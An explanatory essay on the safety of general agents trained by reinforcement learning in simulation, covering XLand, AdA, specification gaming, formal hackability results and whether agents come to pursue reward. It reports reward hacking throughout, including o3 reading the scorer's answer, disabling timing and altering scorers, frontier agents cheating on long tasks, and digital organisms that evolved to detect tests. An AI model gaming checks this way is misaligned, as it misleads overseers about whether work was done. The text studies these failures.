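# The safety of a general AI trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, without human text

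## How a general agent could be trained in simulation without human text

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, also go through some reinforcement learning, but only after far more training on predicting human-written text. An older plan for general AI uses no human text. An agent would start by acting randomly in many simulated worlds and learn its abilities from reward, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game. Such a system is a simulation-trained agent, as opposed to a language-model agent, which is built on a text-predicting network.

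Aligning an agent means getting it to do what its designers and users want. How hard this would be for a simulation-trained agent was mostly a hypothetical question for several years, because language models had taken the lead. Well-funded laboratories have been pursuing the reinforcement learning route again since 2026. The difficulty depends a good deal on how the agent is trained, so this section explains the training first.

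### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement learning problem is divided into time steps. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard or every object in a simulated room. The agent receives an observation of that state, often a partial one like a camera image, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function, which is code or a learned model, scores what happened with a number. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights.

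The adjustments aim at more than the next reward. They aim at the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward that follows the next action, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. A reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one when γ = 0.99, and about 90% when γ = 0.999. Raising γ therefore makes long-range plans more worthwhile for the agent.

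Rewards often come late. A chess program may get no reward until the game ends, and then has to work out which of its forty moves contributed to the result. The usual solution is a value function, a learned estimate of the return to expect from a given situation. After each step, the learning algorithm compares the old estimate, V(s), with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new situation, r + γV(s′). If the second number is higher, things went better than expected, so the algorithm raises V(s) and makes the action more likely next time. Over billions of steps, the estimates for early situations come to reflect much later rewards, and the early moves that lead to those rewards become more likely.

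An agent that has only a policy and a value function is model-free. It acts on trained reflexes, which can be very sophisticated. Other agents also have a world model, a learned predictor of what will follow from their actions. They can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one with the highest predicted return. This difference matters for safety because a model-free agent mostly repeats the sorts of things that earned reward in training, whereas a planner can choose a course of action it has never tried if its model and value function predict a high return.

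### XLand

Training a general agent requires varied worlds, a reward for each task in them, other agents to play with and against, and a way to keep raising the difficulty. In 2021, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a small version of all this, called XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail.

A task in XLand combines a world, a game and the other players. A program generates the worlds by fitting 3D tiles into floors, ramps and walls. It then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colors. Up to three players move around in each world, each with a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

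The designers wrote no separate reward function for each game. They defined a small stock of yes-or-no conditions on the state of the world, such as being near, being on, seeing or holding something, together with their negations. A goal is a list of options, and each option is a list of conditions that must hold at once: for instance, "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it." If φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 when condition j of option i holds in state s and 0 when it does not, then

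r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

so the agent earns 1 at every step at which at least one option holds in full, and 0 otherwise. Hide and seek comes out as a pair of one-condition goals, "see the opponent" and "the opponent does not see me." The agent's network receives an encoding of its own goal along with the camera image, which lets a single policy serve millions of different reward functions. It does not receive the other players' goals. Nor does its policy receive the reward, which only the training algorithm uses.

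Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for a beginner to learn from. Stooke and colleagues therefore tested each proposed task before training on it, with ten episodes for the agent and ten for a policy that acts at random. The agent trained on the task only if it rarely scored very high, it reliably did better than the random policy, and the random policy did badly. Several agents trained in parallel, and from time to time a clearly better one replaced a worse one, passing on its weights and a slightly mutated copy of its settings, including the thresholds for choosing tasks. After some days a new generation of agents began training, at first by copying the best agent of the previous generation and then by playing against it as well. The opponents got stronger, the games more competitive and the goals further from the starting state, without anyone scheduling these changes. Researchers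 call it an autocurriculum when learning agents set one another ever harder challenges in this way. Self-play means training an agent against copies or past versions of itself.

The curriculum was essential. In one test, Stooke and colleagues removed the task filter and the early generations' exploration method, which rewarded the agent for achieving its goal and then for undoing it. Without them, the agent learned nothing meaningful.

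By the end of the fifth generation, each agent had taken 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). It then scored on every test task that a human could score on, all of them new to it, though a single rewarded step counted as scoring. The other main measure, a median of 112% on the test set, is relative to the best mixture of agents trained earlier, not to perfect play. The agents' behavior on hand-written tasks is more informative. They had never met capture the flag or hide and seek, yet played both competently. In a world with no ramp to the upper floor, which could not happen in training, one agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze it in place and walked up. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the agents got 39% of the highest conceivable reward at the first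 attempt and 77% after thirty minutes of further training. Agents trained from scratch for the same thirty minutes mostly got no reward.

The agents' failures are at least as informative as their successes. When Stooke and colleagues put the agents in front of a chasm that needed bridging, the agents walked into it and stayed there. No training world had contained a pit without a way out. The agents could build one ramp but not several in a row. They also failed a task in which another player followed them everywhere and they only had to lead it to a particular floor, because they did not test how the other player would react. After half an hour of practice, they could do an easy version of that task.

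### AdA

XLand's agents mostly had to apply what they already knew, while their successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), had to work out the rules of each new world while playing in it. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added production rules. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The agent might see all, some or none of the rules. These changes brought the number of possible tasks above 10⁴⁰.

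Each task ran for several trials. The world reset between trials, but the agent kept its memory. Since an agent that remembers its mistakes scores better on later trials, ordinary reinforcement learning over billions of tasks produced a network that learns from experience within minutes, with no change to its weights. Unlike the earlier agents, AdA receives its last reward as an input, which it needs to infer the hidden rules. Its policy can therefore depend directly on reward, which matters for whether such agents come to care about reward itself.

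AdA also falls between the model-free agent and the planner. In training, it learned to predict rewards, values and its own actions four steps ahead, but it did not search through long predicted futures before acting.

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved over repeated trials at about the same rate, although the people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever came up in training. Human demonstrations helped in some cases but could not make up for what the training tasks lacked. Performance rose with the size of the network, the length of its memory and the number of training tasks. This pattern resembles the scaling laws of language models, though over only two to three orders of magnitude.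 The largest version had 533 million parameters and learned well only after a period of copying a smaller agent.

To train a general agent this way, designers would add simulated computers, laboratories, factories and economies to XLand's colored blocks, lengthen episodes from minutes to months, and fill the worlds with other learning agents. After training, they would connect the policy to a robot or a real computer and give it goals in the code it learned to interpret in training. This use of a policy outside the simulator in which it learned is called sim-to-real transfer. Nobody has built anything close to such a system. XLand's goals can express only a few physical relations, and it is far from obvious how to write a yes-or-no condition for "the company is well run."

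### Why the route looked promising, and why it stalled

In the 2010s, it was reasonable to guess that general AI would come from reinforcement learning in simulation, without human text. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had begun by imitating human experts. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches through many continuations, using the rules of the game as a perfect world model and the network as a guide. The search picks better moves than the network alone would, so training adjusts the network to match the search's choices, and also to predict the actual result of the game. The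 improved network then improves the search, and because the program plays against itself, its opponent improves along with it.

In 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of agents trained by self-play, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game with hidden information and matches that last most of an hour. Two years later David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo work, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and two colleagues made a more general claim in a paper called "Reward is enough." They hypothesized that intelligence and the abilities associated with it can emerge from maximizing reward, because even a simple goal, pursued well enough in a complicated environment, requires perception, memory, planning, social skill and many other abilities. The hypothesis sets no limit on how much experience this would take. It also concerns only ability, and an agent could become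 very capable by maximizing a reward that its designers would regret choosing.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that the approach stalled because its agents mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward but never made the leap to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. Large collections of human text contained examples of a huge variety of tasks, and models trained on them were immediately far more general. Rewards are also hard to find by random search. A language model chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of about 40,000, so an agent that typed at random would produce a particular ten-fragment answer about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts and would almost never see a reward to learn from. Training the model to imitate human text first brings its attempts much closer to correct answers before reinforcement learning begins.

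### The revival

Silver and Sutton argue that imitation also limits how capable an agent can become. The best human data will run out, and it cannot contain discoveries that people have not made. Human ratings have a similar limit, since an agent cannot learn a strategy from a rater who doesn't recognize its value. They want agents to learn over long streams of experience, with rewards based on consequences in the environment, such as exam results for a tutor or measured strength for a designer of materials. The limit they describe applies only to imitation and human judgment, and they count language models that receive reinforcement learning on mathematics among the early signs of a shift towards learning from experience. They also sketch a reward function that users could adjust. They claim some safety benefits for their approach, but grant that it gives people fewer chances to intervene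 and may make systems harder to interpret.

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes starting with reinforcement learning from scratch. Its best evidence is a controlled version of the comparison between AlphaGo and its successors, on a small 9×9 Go board. One agent learned from reward alone, while the others started by imitating games by the top 100 human players. The reward-only agent won every game against agents trained only by imitation. Against agents trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, it won 66% or 92% of games, depending on the strength of the penalty those agents received for departing from the behavior they had learned by imitation.

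This is decent evidence that the penalty hurts performance, and weaker evidence against imitation as such. Han and colleagues expect that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both training methods would lead to the same play. They defend the comparison by arguing that language models need such a penalty, because without it they tend to drift into gibberish that scores well. They also found that language models, including GPT-4o and o1, did badly at simple tasks in obscure programming languages, but those models are now old.

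They suggest tackling the search problem by starting with logic games that use a tiny vocabulary, then enlarging the vocabulary step by step until the agent can take on natural language. They concede that this would be expensive and that skills learned in badly chosen games may not carry over.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Its stated mission is to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The cofounders who joined by September include three of Silver's colleagues on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent. One of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, also worked on XLand. In June, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing.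 It had no product at the time, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. News coverage since then has reported hires but no technical results.

*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time. His new company, Oak Lab, hopes eventually to run an agent on 20 watts, roughly the power that a human brain uses. Sutton and his cofounder distrust both human data and simulation. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning once it is in the real world. If they are right, an agent trained in simulation would either be less capable than its backers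 hope or keep changing after deployment, and overseers would have to plan for those changes.

The 2026 blog post *Against Pure Reinforcement Learning & For Grounding AI in Human Knowledge* says Sutton's approach may prove the most effective, but calls it by far the most dangerous path to general AI, because the agents could build up their knowledge in a language that no person can read.

### Where the boundary runs

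Both sorts of agent are trained by reinforcement learning, but a language-model agent first learns to predict what a human writer wrote next. This gives its network human concepts and a tendency toward human ways of acting (the human prior), so reinforcement learning adjusts behavior that was recognizable from the start. A simulation-trained agent begins with random movements and learns to repeat those that led to reward. Anything it has in common with people comes from the tasks, the simulator and the structure of its network.

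Real systems can combine human data with reinforcement learning. According to Silver and Sutton, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof was trained on about a hundred thousand formal proofs derived from human mathematics, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues propose introducing language at the end of training. An agent trained this way could talk, but its habits of reasoning, and perhaps its goals, would have formed before it read any text, so most of the worries about simulation-trained agents would still apply.

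An agent can learn from human feedback and still count as trained without human text. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. An agent rewarded when a person approves receives a number with no example of how a person would have done the task, which is far less information than a library of text contains.

People also build the simulators, so some human concepts enter the training, but only those that somebody programmed in. XLand's agents, for example, learned about holding and seeing because its designers put those relations into the goal language.

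An agent that practices in a simulator does not count as simulation-trained if it first learned from human text. For example, the startup Plato builds simulated workplaces where AI agents learn jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*), but a language model trained in one would not qualify.

### Outer misalignment, inner misalignment and instrumental goals

Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the reward function and what the designers want. A small example is an XLand task that rewarded the agent as long as a sphere was neither touching the floor at the bottom of a slope nor held by the agent. The designers wanted the agent to stop the sphere from rolling down. A fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward while it was in the air. The fifth-generation agent wedged the sphere against a wall with its body and collected reward for the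 rest of the episode. The better optimizer came closer to what the designers intended in this case, but it would have moved further away if the reward function had been worse.

Inner misalignment can occur even when the reward function is right. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, and several different goals may produce the same behavior in every training world. For example, if purple pyramids had always stood on the top floor, an agent rewarded for reaching them might have learned to climb instead, and would keep climbing in a world where the pyramid was at the bottom. XLand makes that mistake unlikely by varying goals and worlds millions of times, but this protects only against mistakes that the variation exposes. The agents that walked into the chasm had apparently learned that they could always get out again, which had been true in every world they had trained in. That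 was a false assumption rather than a wrong goal, but a wrong goal could survive training in the same way.

Instrumental goals are goals that help an agent achieve almost any other goal. They include gathering information, acquiring resources, keeping others from interfering, and staying in operation. For example, if someone switches the agent off after the tenth step, the return loses every term from r₁₁ onward, whatever the rewards were for. If those terms would have been positive, the agent gets a higher return by avoiding shutdown. This can affect its behavior only if it knows that it can be switched off and has some way to prevent it, and if γ is high enough for the lost rewards to matter.

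XLand's agents learned some tactics that are useful for many goals. Whatever their own goal was, they sought out other players to see what those players were doing. They also removed any player who held an object they needed, whatever that player intended to do with it. But the games lasted only two minutes, removed players came back after three seconds, and no task let anyone switch an agent off.

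## Exploiting errors in the reward function and the simulator

A designer who wants smooth traffic or a healthy patient has to reward something a computer can measure, such as average speed or blood sugar. This measurable stand-in is a proxy reward. In specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, an agent earns high reward through behavior the designer did not want, while the reward process works as built.

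In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small grid worlds that make it easy to measure the gap between the reward an agent receives and what its designers want, which is scored by a hidden performance function. Two standard reinforcement learning agents learned to collect the reward quite well, but did badly on the hidden score in worlds where the two differed. This was expected, because the learning algorithm has no access to the hidden score.

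### A boat race

Suppose a boat race lasts 1,000 steps, and finishing the course earns a total of 200 points. Off to one side is a loop of targets that keep reappearing, and a boat that circles there earns 30 points every 20 steps. It can complete 50 circuits during the race, for 1,500 points.

At the start of training, the boat moves at random. It almost never completes the course, but it sometimes hits a target. When it does, the reward is higher than the value function predicted, so the algorithm raises the estimated value of nearby positions and makes the boat's last few actions more likely. The boat then hits targets more often and gets better at timing its turns. Once it circles reliably, the positions on the loop have high estimated values. Steering for the finish leads to positions with lower estimated values, so the boat does it less and less.

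Which strategy earns more points depends on the boat's skill. A clumsy boat that needs 200 steps per circuit would earn only 150 points by circling, so it would do better to finish the race. Circling becomes the better strategy once a circuit takes fewer than 150 steps. A designer who had tested only clumsy boats might well conclude that the reward function was fine.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a video game in which players are supposed to finish a boat race quickly but score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect racing ability, and used the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track,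 but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

The targets acted as a shaping reward, which makes a task easier to learn by rewarding steps along the way. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that shaping can change which behavior is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards a move from s to s′ with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If γ is 1, a boat that goes around in a circle loses as much shaping reward as it gains.

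OpenAI suggested some more general remedies. Imitating human players would have solved this case, since nearly all of them try to finish the race, but an agent trained in simulation doesn't start from human behavior. People could also rate the agent's episodes, or the agent could infer a common-sense reward function from many similar games. But the inferred function might be wrong in a new setting. An agent that had played many racing games with small penalties for leaving the road might treat leaving a real road as minor.

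### Errors in the reward and errors in the simulator

The CoastRunners game worked as its programmers intended, and the mistake was to use its score as the reward. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but the simulator's physics or code lets the agent earn it in a way that should be impossible.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of both problems. Most involve evolutionary algorithms, which copy and mutate the candidates that score best on a fitness function. These algorithms work differently from reinforcement learning, but they also select for high scores. The table lists six of the cases.

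| Error in | What earned a high score | What evolved | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Average ground speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | Let the bodies settle before measuring speed |
| Reward | Passing tests of whether a program's output was in sorted order | A program that always returned an empty list | Change the fitness function or forbid the behavior |
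| Reward | Eating food and avoiding poison, which always alternated | Networks that ignored the objects and reversed their last choice | Present the objects in random order |
| Simulator | Swimming speed | Creatures that twitched small body parts to gain energy from errors that built up in the step-by-step calculation of fast motion | Patch the physics |
| Simulator | Movement by soft robots | Tiny bodies that sank into the ground between time steps and vibrated as the simulator pushed them out | More damping, a larger minimum size, finer time steps |
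| Simulator | Getting past walls in a video game | Robots that wiggled their way up the walls | Fix a bug in the game engine |

Fixing one error sometimes exposed another. One researcher wanted creatures that jump, so he rewarded the maximum height of the center of gravity. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and scores rose nearly tenfold. The new creatures were long poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. In another project, physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon and got a solution that put all the atoms at a single point. They patched their model, got a result that violated a different physical law, and gave up on the collaboration.

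Learning and evolutionary algorithms can also exploit ordinary software bugs. In a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, an evolutionary algorithm found braking forces so large that the number overflowed and the program recorded zero force, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. In a 1997 student competition at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one program learned to place a piece extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their internal boards to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited. An agent playing the arcade game Q\*bert found a bug that raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers of the original game had never heard of the bug, though they had worked on a different version.

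Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection shows what can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. The same is true of the list that Krakovna and colleagues maintain, which had about 60 examples in 2020. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller reward would also have required the top face to be above the bottom one and the two blocks to line up. In another, a simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

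A policy that depends on a physics bug will usually fail outside the simulator. But Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, and that designers can make such assumptions about real systems too. For example, the designer of a traffic optimizer might assume that the road network's software has no security holes, and a capable agent might find one. The tic-tac-toe program won by crashing other people's software, which could happen just as easily outside a simulator.

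### When a proxy cannot be gamed

It would be useful to know in advance which proxies are safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal treatment. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

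J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one, though it sometimes scores them equally. If it rewards only the attic, it wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

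The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can choose rooms with some probability. Suppose policy A cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so its expected reward is 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Policy B cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so its expected reward is lower under the proxy (0.4) but higher under the true reward (1.4).

This holds very generally. Suppose that an environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with all slight changes to its action probabilities. Suppose also that neither reward function gives every policy in the set the same return. Skalse and colleagues proved that the two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically. The reason is that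 expected return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a)

where F(s,a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. Each reward function therefore defines one direction of steepest improvement in the space of these visit counts. If the directions for the true reward and the proxy differ at all, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. The theorem still applies if the set includes only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

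For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, Skalse and colleagues found that every reward function does have at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had missed, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that every improvement on an imperfect proxy is a real improvement. It proves that there is a pair of policies where the worse one scores higher on the proxy, but it doesn't show whether training would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, and no one expects training to find that policy.

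*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to simulators. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two sets of transition probabilities, such as the simulator's and the real world's. Again leaving aside trivial cases, if the policy set contains an open set and the two models don't rank all policies identically, some policy looks better than another in the simulator but is worse in reality. For simulators, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee a safe imperfect model.

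Small errors matter more to an agent that plans further ahead. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The simulator and reality cannot both disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

The left side is the agent's effective planning horizon in steps. With δ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and the bound allows a disagreement of about 1 point, out of a maximum return of 100. With γ = 0.999, it allows about 100 points out of 1,000, so the possible error grows from 1% to 10% of the maximum. The bound is loose, and actual errors may be much smaller. Still, a general agent would need long horizons, and nobody could simulate an economy with errors as small as one in ten thousand.

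### Sudden drops as agents get stronger

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how agents trained on flawed rewards behave as they become more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulators of road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic and blood sugar control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured how well the agents did on the true reward. Depending on the environment, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. In some environments they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

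The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell suddenly at a certain network size. In one traffic task the aim was to shorten the average commute, but the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars from a ramp onto the highway with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp, which raised average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down. Tests on the smaller networks would not have revealed this behavior.

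In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for trained agents. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three detectors did only slightly better than chance, or worse than chance, on at least one task.

Some of the five drops are less worrying than others, however. In the blood sugar task, the larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment, though many patients would disagree. In four of the nine cases, a flawed proxy did no harm over the range tested. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the better agents also scored more points in the game, although some found a bug that froze their plane at the start of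 the level.

### Staying close to a known policy

Later work replaced the strict definition of hackability with one closer to what engineers care about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. It counts a reward function as a reasonable proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. Optimizing a flawed proxy therefore doesn't count as reward hacking if it leads to a modest improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition for its guarantees.

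Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of its rewards. The correlation is r, and χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. For example, if r = 0.8 and χ² = 4, the bound guarantees a true gain only if the proxy gain exceeds 1.2 standard deviations. The obvious remedy is to penalize the agent for entering situations that the base policy rarely reaches.

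They tried this on versions of three of the earlier simulators, a language model and a gridworld. In the traffic task, the base policy scored −2,280 on the true reward. Optimizing the proxy alone lowered this to about −57,000, whereas the best version with a penalty reached −1,150, close to the −930 of an agent trained on the true reward. This comparison somewhat favors the penalty method because it uses the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer without access to the true reward would have to guess.

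A suitable base policy is hard to find for a simulation-trained agent. A language-model agent can use its text-predicting network, but a simulation-trained agent starts with only a random policy, and a strong penalty for straying from that policy would prevent it from learning much. Designers could instead use an earlier, well-tested version of the agent, but they would then have to improve it in small steps and check each one.

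### Gaming by current language models

Language models have a human prior and still game their tasks after enough reinforcement learning. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. When it had to write a fast program, for instance, it searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scorer had already computed, returned that, and disabled the timing. Some of these cases involved altering the scorer, which goes beyond specification gaming in the narrow sense.

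Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no concept of a race, o3 apparently understood what its users wanted. When asked ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. On another task, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. So an agent can understand its designer's intentions and still game its reward, and giving a simulation-trained agent human concepts would not be enough to prevent this.

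Agents still cheated often on hard tasks in 2026, despite a commercial incentive to prevent it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. This is over twenty times the rate in the HCAST result, but the two aren't directly comparable because the HCAST result covered all runs, successful or not, on mostly shorter tasks.

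### Would a general agent do the same?

A general agent would probably exploit more errors, mainly because a stronger search finds more of them. The invented boat started circling only once it was skilled enough, and the larger traffic networks found a strategy that the smaller ones missed. A general agent would also have far more options. The CoastRunners boat could only steer, whereas an agent with a computer could look for weaknesses in any software it could reach.

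Nearly all the simulator cases, however, involved narrow agents that did no damage, and developers could often fix the error with a small change to the code. They also have to fix many such errors to get a capable agent at all. For example, an agent that gets its reward by exploiting a physics bug doesn't learn to walk.

Strong search does not always lead to gaming. In Go, the reward for winning is exactly what the designers want and the rules are a perfect simulator, so there is very little to exploit. More search produced better play, including AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which surprised experts. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of one spectrum, and say that there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of surprise. A designer who suppressed every unexpected strategy would also lose the good ones.

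I think the disagreement depends on how many useful tasks resemble Go. Formal mathematics does, because a program can check each proof, but a general agent would also need to do work that doesn't, such as running a company or caring for a patient. Developers also have less commercial incentive to fix errors in that kind of work, because the incentive applies mainly to errors that make the agent do badly on their own measurements. For example, one of the flawed traffic rewards measured speed only near the merge, so a developer who relied on that measurement would have seen nothing wrong.

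Repairs also depend on somebody noticing the problem, which is hard when an agent trains on millions of tasks. A story in Lehman and colleagues shows that a check can itself be exploited. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that outpaced their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop reproducing during the test. When he made the inputs match those of the normal environment, the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so many still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking how fast each lineage reproduced in the normal environment.

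## Whether the agent would come to pursue reward itself

The CoastRunners boat scored a lot of points, but we can't tell from its behavior whether it was pursuing points, pursuing targets, or just repeating turns that had worked before. A reward-seeking agent chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward, while another agent might value the things that training rewarded. The two agents behave the same as long as those things and the reward go together. They behave differently when they find a way to get reward without doing the task, or when they leave the simulator and no reward function is running.

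### What reward does to the network

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training on reward will not, in general, produce an agent that mainly values reward. The argument starts from how the simplest algorithms change the network. In a policy-gradient method, the agent plays an episode and the algorithm then changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α · R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

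Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would most increase that probability. R is the episode's total reward, and α is a small number the designer picks. The reward determines how far the weights move, but the network doesn't need to receive it as an input or represent it anywhere.

Suppose a network has a single weight, which is the log-odds of going right instead of left. The weight starts at 0, so the agent goes right half the time. The agent goes right once, and the weight is updated with a learning rate α of 0.1. If the reward is 1, the weight rises to 0.05 and the probability of going right becomes 51.2%. If the reward is 2, the probability becomes 52.5%. The larger reward changes the weight more, but nothing in the network represents reward.

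Most current algorithms replace R with the difference between the return and the value function's estimate of it. The value function does predict reward, but a model-free agent can often run without it after training.

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about trash and cans, so the update strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button triggers the updates. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, because thoughts about the button played no part in the behavior that training strengthened. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less trash would end up in the can.

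A common objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should select agents that want reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for agents that want something else that always accompanies reward. If the exit is the only red object in every training maze, an agent that looks for red objects does as well as one that looks for reward. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. This comparison shows that selection doesn't guarantee reward-seeking, but it is little evidence of how likely reward-seeking is.

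Theorems show that certain algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return, even if that policy exploits the button. But these theorems assume that the agent tries everything, which would soon destroy a real robot.

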